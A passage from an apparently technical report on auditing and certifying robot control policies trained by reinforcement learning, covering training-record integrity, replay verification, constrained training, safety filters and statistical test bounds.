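One experiment tested whether access to earlier rounds helped the system recommend which recordings to collect next. The final success rate at stacking cubes was 83.3% with access and 70.0% without it. At opening a drawer, the rates were 78.9% and 66.7%.

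So the record helps developers. It is still unclear whether it helps an inspector, because nobody in the study tried to find a planted error or reconstruct a disputed policy from the record alone. *RoboLineage* also acknowledges that it did not measure the separate contribution of the dataset locks. The delivery robot did not learn from recordings, so its maker would have to change the design to lock the simulator, the reward code, the randomisation ranges and the seed instead.

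### Hashes and ledgers

A laboratory that keeps its own hashes can alter a file, compute the new hash and update every entry that refers to it. An append-only ledger exposes such changes because each entry contains the hash of the one before. Changing an old entry alters every later hash, which anyone with a recent copy will notice. Someone other than the laboratory, such as the notified body, must hold at least one copy.

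A Merkle tree lets the maker put a single hash on the ledger instead of thousands of snapshots. The maker hashes each file, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains, called the root, which goes on the ledger. To prove later that a file belonged to the set, the maker reveals the file and a short list of other hashes, about 14 for a set of 10,000 files. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed such a tree for training data. After the root is recorded, the inspector chooses which batches to see, and the rest of the data stays confidential.

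A root hash published on a ledger lets others check whether a training record has changed since that date. It does not show that the record was true, since a maker can hash an invented log as easily as a real one. Someone has to repeat at least part of the training to find out whether it happened as described.

### Running the training again

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to check the record of a training run. The developer saves the network's weights at regular intervals, along with the training settings and the order of the training data. An inspector loads one snapshot, repeats the training up to the next, and checks that the resulting weights match that next snapshot within a set tolerance.

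They also showed why the inspector should not simply repeat the whole run. They trained an image classifier twice with the same starting weights, data order and settings, and the final weights of the two runs were 96% as far apart as those of two unrelated models. Over a single training step, the difference was only 0.1%. Switching on the software's deterministic mode reduced the 96% to 57%, but it slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point, and it did not help for a larger network.

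The cause is rounding. If a computer keeps three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each sum rounds down, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Graphics processors (GPUs) add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip and can vary between runs. Each training step starts from the result of the last, so the small differences accumulate.

Engineers can remove this obstacle. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a language model with 1.61 billion parameters so that anyone can repeat any single step on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same bits. They fixed the order of every sum and replaced the usual random number generators, which give different numbers on different chips even from the same seed, with one that computes each number from the seed and that number's position in the sequence. The whole run is too long for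 one machine to repeat, so they propose that many volunteers each check a few steps.

Making a computation exactly repeatable slows it down. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a speed loss of about 20% in matrix multiplication for one method that fixes the order of sums. *Hawkeye* (2026) leaves the original training unchanged and imitates the rounding of a given Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor. It reproduced every large matrix multiplication in its tests, and the inspector only has to know which chip the developer used.

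The simulator is a further obstacle in reinforcement learning because it generates the data during training. In *GPUSimBench*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested seven simulators that run on GPUs, including the widely used Isaac Lab and Genesis. In one test, a ball rolls down a ramp into 27 stacked cubes, and they compared where the cubes ended up over ten runs. The results differed significantly between runs with identical starting conditions, though some simulators were more consistent than others. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) attributes such differences in the older IsaacGym to the GPU, which may perform operations in a different order each time. The resulting differences in the last digits grow over thousands of simulated robots and time steps. A fixed seed therefore does not guarantee the same policy.

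A training run can be repeated with the same result in a simulator built for the purpose. In *GzDRL* (2026), five training runs of a hovering task with the same seed gave learning curves that matched, while the curves from five runs with different seeds varied widely. But those runs used eight parallel simulations on the same hardware, and many robot policies need thousands of parallel simulations.

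A maker who depends on a fast but unrepeatable simulator could store every sensor reading, action and reward from training, so that an inspector could repeat the weight updates without running the simulator. The delivery robot's 500 episodes have at most 500 steps each, and each step consists of 48 readings, two wheel speeds and a reward. At four bytes per number, the record would take up at most 51 MB. The inspector would still have to check that the simulator produces such data, but could do so over short stretches, in which rounding errors have less time to grow. Collisions would remain difficult to check, because a tiny difference before an impact can become a large one after it.

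**Spot checks** are usually enough to catch a run that is largely invented. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, let the inspector pick segments of 50 training steps at random, after the developer has committed to the record. If a fraction $s$ of the run never took place and the inspector repeats $k$ segments, the chance of missing the fraud is at most

$$(1-s)^k.$$

If a tenth of the run were invented, checking ten randomly drawn segments would miss it up to 35% of the time. In the experiments, the miss rate was between 31% and 49%, depending on the type of network and partly because of unlucky draws. Catching 95% of such runs requires checking 29 segments. The checks themselves took less than two seconds. But the full method also requires the inspector to train a separate model for comparison, which brings the total computation to between 1.5 and 2.3 times that of a complete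 retraining.

The networks in these experiments had 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, about the size of many robot policies, but none was trained by reinforcement learning. The ledger exists only as a design. If someone tampers with a single segment, ten random spot checks find it only 1.5% to 12% of the time. Researchers have also published successful forgeries of some proof-of-learning records.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

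A related method, proof-of-training-data, is meant to show which data a model was trained on. Donaghy and colleagues point out that both this method and proof-of-learning give only probable answers, and that a developer can plant a hidden behaviour using a handful of data points, which these checks may miss.

With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can convince an inspector that a computation took place exactly as stated, without revealing the data or the weights. The inspector checks a short mathematical object instead of repeating the computation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that such proofs are much harder to produce for training than for a single use of a finished model, because training is long, usually involves random choices, and each step depends on the one before.

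The proofs therefore take a long time to produce. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that Kaizen, one of the more practical systems, needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. At that rate, a proof for the classifier that Jia and colleagues trained in 78,000 steps would take more than two years. Most earlier protocols handled only very simple models such as logistic regression.

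Liang and colleagues avoid this burden by proving the finished model's test score instead. The developer commits to the finished weights, the inspector then chooses test inputs, and the developer proves what score the committed weights achieve on them. For a language model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. The proof covers only the finished model, so despite the name "proof of training" it is product evidence and doesn't show how the weights were produced.

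| Method | What the inspector can confirm | Largest model in these studies | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay (Donaghy and colleagues) | Any single training step | 1.61 billion parameters | Slower training; many helpers to cover a whole run |
| Random spot checks (Nguyen and colleagues) | That most of the run took place | 500,000 parameters | 1.5 to 2.3 times a retraining |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training (Kaizen) | Every step, with data and weights hidden | VGG-11 | About 15 minutes per step |
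| Zero-knowledge proof about finished weights (Liang and colleagues) | The score on the inspector's own inputs | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the main operations |

For robots, exact replay looks like a better choice than zero-knowledge proofs. The main advantage of the proofs is secrecy, which a confidentiality agreement with the notified body can also provide. Most policies are also small enough for an inspector to repeat the entire training, provided that the simulator gives the same results on each run.

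The order of events in the last method is worth copying even without the cryptography. If the delivery robot's maker deposits a hash of the weights before the test team chooses the starting positions, the maker cannot tune the policy to them.

### Choosing the best of twenty policies

Suppose the maker of the delivery robot trains twenty policies with different seeds. Each has a true collision rate of 5%, so none is better than any other. The maker tests each on 100 episodes and submits the one with the fewest collisions. For a single policy, the chance of at most one collision is

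$$0.95^{100}+100\times 0.05\times 0.95^{99}\approx 0.037.$$

The chance that at least one of the twenty does this well is

$$1-(1-0.037)^{20}\approx 0.53.$$

So more often than not, the maker can truthfully report a policy with no more than one collision in 100 episodes. An inspector who sees only that run, with its one collision, would conclude from the usual calculation, with 95% confidence, that the collision rate is below 4.7%, when it is actually 5%. The training record of the chosen run may be authentic, and every replay would confirm it.

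An inspector who sees all twenty runs can correct for the policy having been chosen from among them. The simplest way is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error by twenty, which raises the upper limit on the chosen policy's collision rate from 4.7% to 7.9%. The inspector would also see about 100 collisions in the total of 2,000 episodes, and would want a good reason to believe that the chosen policy is an exception.

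Makers sometimes have a good reason to choose among seeds, because policies do differ from seed to seed. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) trained policies for a cheap robot arm with several seeds. With 100 demonstrations, one seed's policy succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, while another's failed all ten and then failed all ten again in a retest. With 200 demonstrations, the second seed's policy scored 7 out of 10 and the first seed's scored 3, but the second seed's policy scored only 2 in a retest six days later. A maker who had chosen that policy for its score of 7 would have been relying at least partly on luck.

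The correction works only if the record includes every run, which is the hardest thing to verify. Replay can show that a recorded run took place, but not that there were no others. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately let developers experiment without using the ledger and register only the runs they want verified. A maker could therefore try twenty seeds in private and register only the run that happened to turn out best.

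*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests that inspectors at large data centres sample the weights on the chips at various times and that the developer produce a matching training record for each sample. A run that the developer left out would show up as weights without a record. This method is hardly practical for a robot policy that somebody can train on a desktop computer over a weekend.

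If the inspector cannot be sure of seeing every run, a fresh test is safer. The maker commits to one policy, and the inspector runs it for 1,000 new episodes. If the true collision rate is 5%, about 50 episodes will end in a collision, even if the first test happened to show fewer. This takes very little time or effort in a simulator. On a physical robot, 1,000 missions take weeks and 50 collisions cause damage, so the full record is much more useful there.

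### What an authentic record establishes

If the hashes match, the replay reproduces the weights, and all twenty runs are in the delivery robot's record, the inspector knows that the recorded code, simulator, reward function and seed produced the weights on the robot. That rules out a swapped file or an undisclosed change to the reward function.

*Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, 2026) treats a training log as evidence that a procedure ran, not as a description of the resulting behaviour. An inspector cannot use the log to determine how the robot will behave, but it is still a good guide to what to test. If the simulator never used a friction coefficient below 0.6, the policy has not been trained for a wet loading bay with a coefficient of 0.3, so the inspector knows to test the robot there first. The inspector can learn only from that test whether the robot stops in time.

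## Training under safety constraints

Makers can also build safety into training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a collision is one more penalty in the reward, and a policy can offset it by arriving sooner. Constrained training maximises the reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a set limit. The training record then states the limit the run aimed to meet, which much more closely resembles the requirement a certifier has to check. The certifier still has to check whether the finished policy meets the limit and whether the limit expresses the requirement.

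### Maximising reward under a cost limit

The formal description of the problem is a constrained Markov decision process. It adds a cost function $C$ and a limit $d$ to the states, actions, transitions and rewards of the ordinary kind. For the delivery robot, $C$ could be 1 for every time step in an unsafe zone and 0 otherwise. The expected cost is a discounted sum, like the expected return, and the problem is

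$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}C(s_t,a_t)\right]\le d.$$

A maker can add further cost functions, for collisions or tipping over, each with its own limit. Somebody has to write these functions, and training places no limit on a hazard that nobody included.

The simpler approach is to subtract the cost from the reward with a fixed weight, but the weight is hard to choose. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Constrained Policy Optimization* with a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred a cost outside a narrower safe area. With a weight of 1, the policies incurred very high costs, and with a weight of 5, they kept the cost low but never learned to earn any reward. Constrained methods search for the weight during training, so the developer only has to set a limit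 on the cost.

### The Lagrangian method

The most common method turns the constrained problem into a single score,

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi)-d\bigr),$$

where the weight $\lambda$, called the multiplier, is never negative. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes it as a learned price of violation. Training alternates between the policy and the price:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and estimate its return and cost.
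2. Adjust the policy's weights to raise $J-\lambda J_C$ at the current price.
3. Update the price to $\max(0,\ \lambda+\alpha(J_C-d))$, where $\alpha$ is a step size. The price rises if the cost is over the limit and falls if it is under.
4. Repeat until training ends.

Suppose the delivery robot can take a short route through a busy aisle, which includes 20 time steps in unsafe zones, or a long route, which includes none. The short route earns 9 more reward, the limit is 10 unsafe steps, and discounting plays no role. The short route scores higher when $20\lambda<9$, so the policy takes it whenever the penalty $\lambda$ per unsafe step is below 0.45. With $\alpha=0.01$ and $\lambda$ starting at 0, the policy takes the short route for five rounds, and $\lambda$ rises by 0.1 after each. At 0.5, the policy switches to the long route. With no unsafe steps, $\lambda$ drops back to 0.4 and the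 policy returns to the short route. The number of unsafe steps then keeps alternating between 0 and 20 and never settles at 10.

In this example, the policy responds immediately when the Lagrange multiplier changes. A neural network needs many updates to respond, and the multiplier keeps rising in the meantime. By the time the policy meets the safety limit, the multiplier is far too high, so the policy becomes overcautious until the multiplier has fallen too low again. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the swings between violation and excessive caution to this delay.

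Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that the multiplier accumulates past errors, which makes it an integral controller, a type prone to overshoot. They added a term for the current error and one for how fast the cost is changing, and both damp the swings. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) also estimates disturbances to the cost, though its tests are all in simulation.

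Damping helps less when the policy discovers a new behaviour. In one of Achiam and colleagues' comparisons, a Lagrangian method roughly met its cost limit until about iteration 350, when the four-legged robot learned to run and the cost rose sharply. A flat cost curve early in a training record is therefore weak evidence about later costs.

### An average over policies and the policy that ships

After 1,000 rounds of the two-route example, the average cost of all the policies is 10.04, almost exactly the limit. The last policy has a cost of 0, but one more round of training would produce a policy with a cost of 20.

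Most theorems about Lagrangian methods concern the average over the policies from a training run. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the guarantee holds for a mixture policy, which stores every policy from the run and draws one at random for each use. The mixture exceeds the limit by at most a small error, but any single policy in it may violate the limit badly. A robot's maker ships one set of weights, usually the last, so the guarantee doesn't cover the shipped policy. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) includes an experiment in which a standard method oscillates and its last policy violates the limit.

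Randomness causes a second problem. The best solution to the two-route example is to toss a coin before each trip, which gives an expected cost of 10. Lu and colleagues note that the best policy under a cost limit is in general random. Developers often switch off the randomness before deployment so that the robot behaves repeatably. Here that would leave a policy with a cost of either 20 or 0, neither of which matches the cost measured in training.

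Newer theory covers the last policy. Lu and colleagues reward the policy for keeping some randomness and damp the multiplier, and they prove that the final policy then comes within an error $\epsilon$ of the limit after a number of updates that grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$. Halving the error therefore takes about eleven times as many updates. The proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and policies that follow a simple formula in chosen features. It does not cover neural networks, so somebody still has to measure the constraint cost of a robot policy's final weights.

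Shipping the saved snapshot with the lowest measured cost raises the same problem as picking the best of twenty seeds, and it requires the same correction or a fresh test.

### The bound of Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues wanted a guarantee for every policy produced during training. Their method, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), limits how much the policy may change in one update. It measures the change by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the old and new policies' action probabilities. This divergence, averaged over states, must stay below a step size $\delta$. Among the policies that meet this condition and whose estimated cost is within the cost limit, CPO picks the one with the highest estimated reward.

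These estimates come from episodes of the old policy, so they become less accurate as the new policy moves away from it. The theorem limits the resulting error:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The term $\epsilon_C$ compares the two policies in the state where they differ most. It is the change in expected future cost if the robot follows the new policy for one step there and the old one afterwards. For typical values of $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, with $\epsilon_C=1$, the permitted overshoot is

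$$\frac{\sqrt{0.02}\times 0.99\times 1}{0.01^2}\approx 1{,}400.$$

If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed $1/(1-0.99)=100$. The theorem thus permits an overshoot fourteen times as large as the highest cost any policy could incur, so even a robot that spent every moment in an unsafe zone would satisfy the bound. To reduce the permitted overshoot to 1, the developers would need a step size of about $5\times10^{-9}$, two million times smaller, and training would make almost no progress. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that updates with a strict guarantee would be too small in practice and present CPO as an approximation. The theorem also assumes that the costs are known exactly, whereas developers estimate them from a limited number of episodes.

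CPO did much better in their experiments than the theorem would suggest. In simulations of a moving point, the four-legged robot and a simple humanoid, it kept the cost close to the limit, while the Lagrangian method overshot and undershot it. However, *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) reports that CPO failed to converge on a drone task. An entry of "trained with CPO" in a technical file therefore means that the maker used a method that often works, but showing that it worked for a particular controller requires measuring the finished policy.

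### What a limit on expected cost permits

Suppose one policy collides once in 5% of its missions, and another collides five times in 1% of its missions, perhaps because it gets stuck against a shelf and keeps pushing. Both average 0.05 collisions per mission, so a limit on expected cost doesn't distinguish between them. Only the second policy would meet a requirement that at most 2% of missions involve any collision, and only the first would meet a requirement that no mission include repeated collisions.

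Discounting weakens the limit further. With $\gamma=0.99$, a collision at time step 200 counts for $0.99^{200}\approx0.13$ of a collision at the start. Imrie and colleagues' requirement for the delivery vehicle allows a collision in 10% of missions. If the developers express it as a limit of 0.1 on discounted cost, a policy that collides at step 200 in 74% of its missions still meets it. Because missions end after a finite time, the developers can avoid this by not discounting the cost, but then $1-\gamma$ is zero and the CPO bound becomes infinite.

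Rare accidents also give the algorithm little to learn from. Suppose the limit is one collision in 10,000 missions, the policy exactly meets it, and each update uses a batch of 1,000 missions. About nine batches in ten contain no collisions, so the algorithm lowers the penalty for collisions. Most of the others contain one, which makes the measured rate ten times the limit, so the algorithm raises the penalty sharply. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) shows that the variance of such an estimate, relative to the square of its true value, scales as $1/(pN)$ for a violation probability $p$ and $N$ episodes. Reducing the error to around 10% would require a million missions for every update. Developers can instead constrain something more frequent, such as time spent too close to an obstacle, but then they need separate evidence of how it relates to collisions.

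### Limits on tail risk

A stricter approach is to limit the probability of a bad mission. If $c$ is the total cost of one mission, the constraint is

$$P(c>\ell)\le\varepsilon,$$

for example a probability of at most 2% that the robot spends more than 20 steps in unsafe zones. Finance calls this a value-at-risk limit. A related limit, conditional value at risk, applies to the average cost of the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of missions. For the worst 1%, that average is one collision for the first policy above and five for the second, so this limit does tell them apart.

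Tangri and Calliess replace the probability with something easier to estimate. Cantelli's inequality holds for any distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$P(c\ge\ell)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+(\ell-\mu)^2}\qquad(\mu<\ell).$$

Their method, Canary, is designed to keep the right-hand side below $\varepsilon$. They compared it with four others on three simulated tasks. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs on a limited battery, and the cost is energy use. In PointGoal, rebuilt from the widely used Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, a robot drives to a target around hazards. In IcyLake, an agent walks across a grid of 16 squares, some of them icy. The constraint allowed at most a 2% chance of exceeding the cost limit, and they trained each method with 30 seeds. The table gives the share of runs that met the constraint.

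| Method | What it limits | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, a standard method | Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CPO | Measured share of bad episodes | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| CPPO, a Lagrangian method | Average of the worst episodes | 3% | 47% | 0% |
| CVaR-CPO | Average of the worst episodes | 0% | 87% | 53% |
| Canary | Cantelli's inequality | 100% | 87% | 87% |

Most of the constrained runs missed the limit they were trained to meet. Canary did best overall, but its policies earned little reward. On EcoAnt and PointGoal it earned about 6% of what unconstrained PPO earned, and a robot can stay within limits by barely moving. The percentages are also averages over the second half of each run, so they do not describe the final weights.

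Even where Canary succeeded, its low violation rates were measured rather than guaranteed. On EcoAnt and PointGoal, no run satisfied the Cantelli condition by the end. The limit lay a median of 6.1 and 5.0 standard deviations above the mean cost, respectively, for which the inequality guarantees only that the violation rates are at most 2.6% and 3.8%. The measured rates were 0.2% and 1.1%. To guarantee a rate of at most $10^{-4}$ with this inequality, the limit would have to lie 100 standard deviations above the mean. Assuming a normal distribution instead would have put the EcoAnt rate at around one in a billion, about two million times too low.

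Comparisons like this one deserve some caution, because the people who run them have usually invented one of the methods. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tried to replicate several published studies of safe training using the original code. They found that some studies had given the new method easier starting positions or had tuned only the new method's settings. Once they corrected for this, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

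### Limits on every state

Many safety requirements apply at every moment. For example, a robot must never come within 30 cm of a person, no matter how safely it behaved earlier in the mission. A limit on each state expresses this directly, and both of the colliding policies above would violate it. In the Lagrangian version, every state needs its own multiplier, which sets the weight of the penalty for violating the limit there, so *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network* trains a second neural network to output the multipliers. Using this second network makes the oscillation worse, so the method adds another penalty that responds immediately to violations.

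The penalties are still learned from experience, so a state that never occurred in training had no influence on them, and the policy's behaviour there depends on how both networks happen to generalise. Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, make the broader criticism that methods that learn from observed safety violations can only find out what is unsafe by doing it. Even for a pendulum described by two numbers, earlier methods needed at least 80 unsafe attempts. These are harmless in a simulator, but 80 falls or collisions could destroy a physical robot.

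### Safety filters and barrier functions

A safety filter uses a model of how the robot moves, so it can predict danger instead of experiencing it.

It is not enough for the filter to check whether the robot is touching something. At 1 metre per second and 2 cm from a wall the delivery robot has not collided yet, but nothing can prevent the collision. The filter therefore needs to know which states still leave a way out. A barrier function $h$ marks them with its sign and meets three conditions:

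- $h(s)\ge 0$ in every state where the robot may start.
- $h(s)<0$ in every unsafe state.
- From any state with $h(s)\ge 0$, the controlled robot moves to another state with $h\ge 0$.

By the third condition, a robot that starts in the region where $h\ge0$ never leaves it, and by the second that region contains no unsafe state. For a robot that drives straight at an obstacle, a suitable function is the distance $x$ minus the braking distance,

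$$h(x,v)=x-\frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

where $v$ is the speed, $\mu$ the friction coefficient and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. With more complicated robots it can be hard to find such a function, and proving it valid for every state takes a separate mathematical argument.

If $f(s,a)$ is the model's prediction of the next state, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

$$a_{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_{a}\ \lVert a-\pi(s)\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(f(s,a))\ge 0.$$

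The filter leaves the policy's action unchanged if it is already acceptable, and otherwise makes the smallest change that keeps the robot in the safe region.

Suppose the delivery robot is 20 cm from an obstacle and moving at 1 metre per second, and the policy's output would keep it at that speed. The filter acts ten times a second and assumes a friction coefficient of 0.8. After one more step, the robot will be 10 cm from the obstacle and able to stop in about 6 cm, so the filter allows the step. A second step at the same speed would end in a collision, so the filter makes the robot brake to 0.58 metres per second by the end of that step, which leaves just enough room to stop.

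On a wet floor with a friction coefficient of 0.3, the same robot needs 17 cm to stop. The filter first intervenes 10 cm from the obstacle, so the robot hits it at 0.6 metres per second or more. The proof is still correct for the model, but on this floor the robot brakes less sharply than the model predicts.

Another design, the predictive filter, has no explicit barrier function. At each step it searches for a short sequence of actions that would bring the robot to a known safe state, and it allows the policy's action only if such a sequence would still exist afterwards. A simplex filter switches to a simple backup controller when the robot is about to leave the safe region.

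### Training with a filter in place

A filter can also operate during training, so that the policy explores without breaking anything. Luo and Ma start from a safe but useless policy. Their algorithm alternates between learning a model of the robot's motion, a barrier function and a better policy, and it enlarges the safe region as the model improves. On tasks with two to four state variables, it caused no violations in training, whereas earlier methods caused hundreds before reaching decent rewards. Luo and Ma state that they offer no formal guarantee, because the model and the barrier function are both neural networks whose worst-case errors nobody can bound.

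In *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024) also learn the model from data, which they collect with a safe but poor controller. They use several networks and reject an action if any of them predicts a violation. Their method had fewer violations than constrained training, and none when they added a rough physical model of the system. The assurance from a filter depends heavily on what engineers already know about the robot.

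How well a safety filter protects a robot depends partly on what the filter can sense. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) tested a filter on driving tasks from Safety Gym, the forerunner of Safety-Gymnasium, with ten seeds per method. At each step, the filter computes every position that the robot and the obstacles could reach and checks that the robot could still stop in time. It prevented all collisions with hazards and moving obstacles. But one obstacle can block another from the robot's laser sensor, so Thumm and colleagues gave the filter the exact position of each obstacle. A delivery robot in a warehouse doesn't have that information. If a chair leg stands between two of its laser beams, a filter that relies on those beams misses it just as the policy does.

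Frequent interventions are a problem because repeated hard braking wears out the robot's hardware and startles people. In a simulated task with a six-jointed arm next to a moving person, Thumm and colleagues' filter intervened in 2.5% of steps, or ten times in a full 400-step episode. Replacing risky actions earlier, before an emergency stop became necessary, cut this to about once per episode. A Lagrangian method that penalized each intervention failed to learn a useful policy for the arm. It did much better in one of the driving tasks, where it reduced violations of a rule against pressing the wrong button, which the filter could not enforce. Constrained training may suit rules of that kind, whose violation hurts nobody.

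### Removing the filter after training

A policy trained with a safety filter may have learned to avoid danger itself or to rely on the filter. To find out which, Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 policies, with ten random seeds for each setup. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two and three dimensions. They tested each trained policy 100 times with the filter and 100 times without it.

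Whether a policy came to depend on the filter varied with the task, the training method and the seed. With one type of filter and PPO, the pendulum policies succeeded every time, with or without the filter. In two-dimensional docking, average success was 92% with the filter and 34% without it. When training included a penalty for each intervention by the filter, those rates were 73% and 46%. In three-dimensional docking, the policies trained with the penalty did about equally well, at 89% with the filter and 92% without it. The policies that succeeded most consistently without a filter had been trained without one, using a penalty for violations instead.

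Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues ran a similar study with a predictive filter and a small drone, the Crazyflie 2.0. In simulation the drone had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure, so following the path exactly meant breaking the limits. They trained every variant with five seeds and tested it from 100 starting points. Some variants also had a penalty that grew with the size of the filter's corrections. The score measures how closely the drone followed the path, with a maximum of 250.

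| Training | Training steps outside the limits | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 82.8% | 200 | 222 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 67.0% | 210 | 222 |
| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 0.22% | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 0.22% | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, correction penalty 100 | 0.22% | 202 | 202 |

No policy broke the limits in tests with the filter on, but all the variants did with it off, although higher penalties led to fewer violations. The last two rows are the most useful to a certifier because they show a failure that a test of task performance would have missed. These policies flew just as well without the filter, so their scores suggested they no longer depended on it, but they still left the permitted area.

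The two studies differ partly because the drone could earn more reward by exceeding its limits, while a spacecraft earns more by docking gently. The delivery robot is probably closer to the drone, since the quickest route often passes close to obstacles.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also flew a real Crazyflie drone with policies trained in simulation. The policies trained with the filter followed the path up to 20% better than one trained without a filter or a penalty. The predictive filter assumes a maximum error in its model of the drone. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured errors as large as 0.127, but because of outliers they set the assumed maximum at 0.052, the average plus three standard deviations. This is sensible for an experiment, but it matters to a certifier because the guarantee did not cover some errors that had already occurred.

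If the filter stays on and its assumptions hold, the safety argument depends on the filter and hardly at all on how the maker trained the policy. Training matters when those assumptions fail, as on the wet floor, where the filter intervenes too late and the robot depends on whatever caution its policy has learned. A policy trained with the filter on may have learned very little caution, so the certifier should have it tested on that floor with the filter both on and off.

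## Statistical guarantees from training and test episodes

A test of the finished weights, with or without a filter, gives the certifier a count, such as no collisions in 1,000 missions. The requirement is a rate, so someone has to work out which rates that count rules out. This is easiest if the test missions played no part in training. Other methods reuse the training episodes, which could greatly reduce the testing a maker has to do if the training record contains the necessary data.

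### Counting failures in fresh missions

If a policy fails with probability $p$ in each mission, independently of the others, the chance of $n$ missions without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show that the delivery robot collides at most once in 10,000 missions, its maker needs about 30,000 missions without a collision. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, give the general formula for $k$ failures, where the bound with confidence $1-\delta$ is the $p$ that solves

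$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j}=\delta.$$

With one collision in the test, the maker needs about 47,000 missions instead of 30,000.

The same arithmetic applies to hours of operation. Demonstrating a limit of one dangerous failure per million hours, the strict end of the lowest integrity level in IEC 61508, takes about three million failure-free hours. That is about 340 years for one robot running day and night, or 3.4 years for a fleet of 100, and the count restarts whenever the maker changes the weights. Less strict targets are practical to test directly. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) cites an aviation limit of $10^{-3}$ per flight hour for failures with minor effects, such as physical discomfort for passengers, which would take 3,000 failure-free hours, or 125 days, to demonstrate. Pai expects regulators to require such numerical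 targets for learned components.

A policy that only just meets its requirement will almost certainly fail such a test. If its true collision rate is exactly one in 10,000, it has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 missions without a collision. If its rate is a tenth of that, the chance is 74%.

These tests are quick to run in a simulator. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, needed about a hundredth of a second to simulate one drive through a field of obstacles, and at that speed 30,000 missions take five minutes. But this speed also lets a maker restart the count after every collision until almost any policy completes 30,000 clean missions in a row. With a policy that collides at twice the permitted rate, this takes about two million missions on average, or less than six hours of computing. The certifier therefore has to fix the number of missions in advance or use a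 formula that stays valid whenever the tester stops. Wang (2026), in *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, uses such a formula and also keeps the episodes that certify a policy separate from those that train it.

A person or a program also has to judge whether each mission failed. Wan and colleagues describe a common method in simulation, a true-or-false check on the final state. This check would pass a delivery robot that reached its destination after clipping a shelf. If a checker misses half of all collisions, 30,000 missions with no recorded collisions only establish an upper limit of two collisions per 10,000 missions.

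Wang proves that easily collected signals sometimes cannot replace a check of the real outcome, no matter how many are collected. The proof compares two possible worlds with identical signals but opposite outcomes. For example, a door may look the same whether or not the room behind it is safe. A method that never checks an outcome cannot tell the two worlds apart, so in at least one of them it has at least a 50% chance of returning a poor policy.

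### PAC-Bayes bounds

A policy's results in its training environments overstate how well it will do in new ones, because training adjusted its weights to suit the environments it trained in. In the extreme case, a large network could memorise a safe route through each of 1,000 training layouts and crash in the next one. Most training episodes also come from earlier versions of the policy, so the methods that derive a bound from training treat the environments (the layouts, objects or starting positions) as the data. The maker runs the finished policy again in each environment and counts the failures.

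PAC-Bayes theory then adds a penalty for how much the policy has learned from those environments. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the bound holds with high probability and up to a margin. The calculation has four steps:

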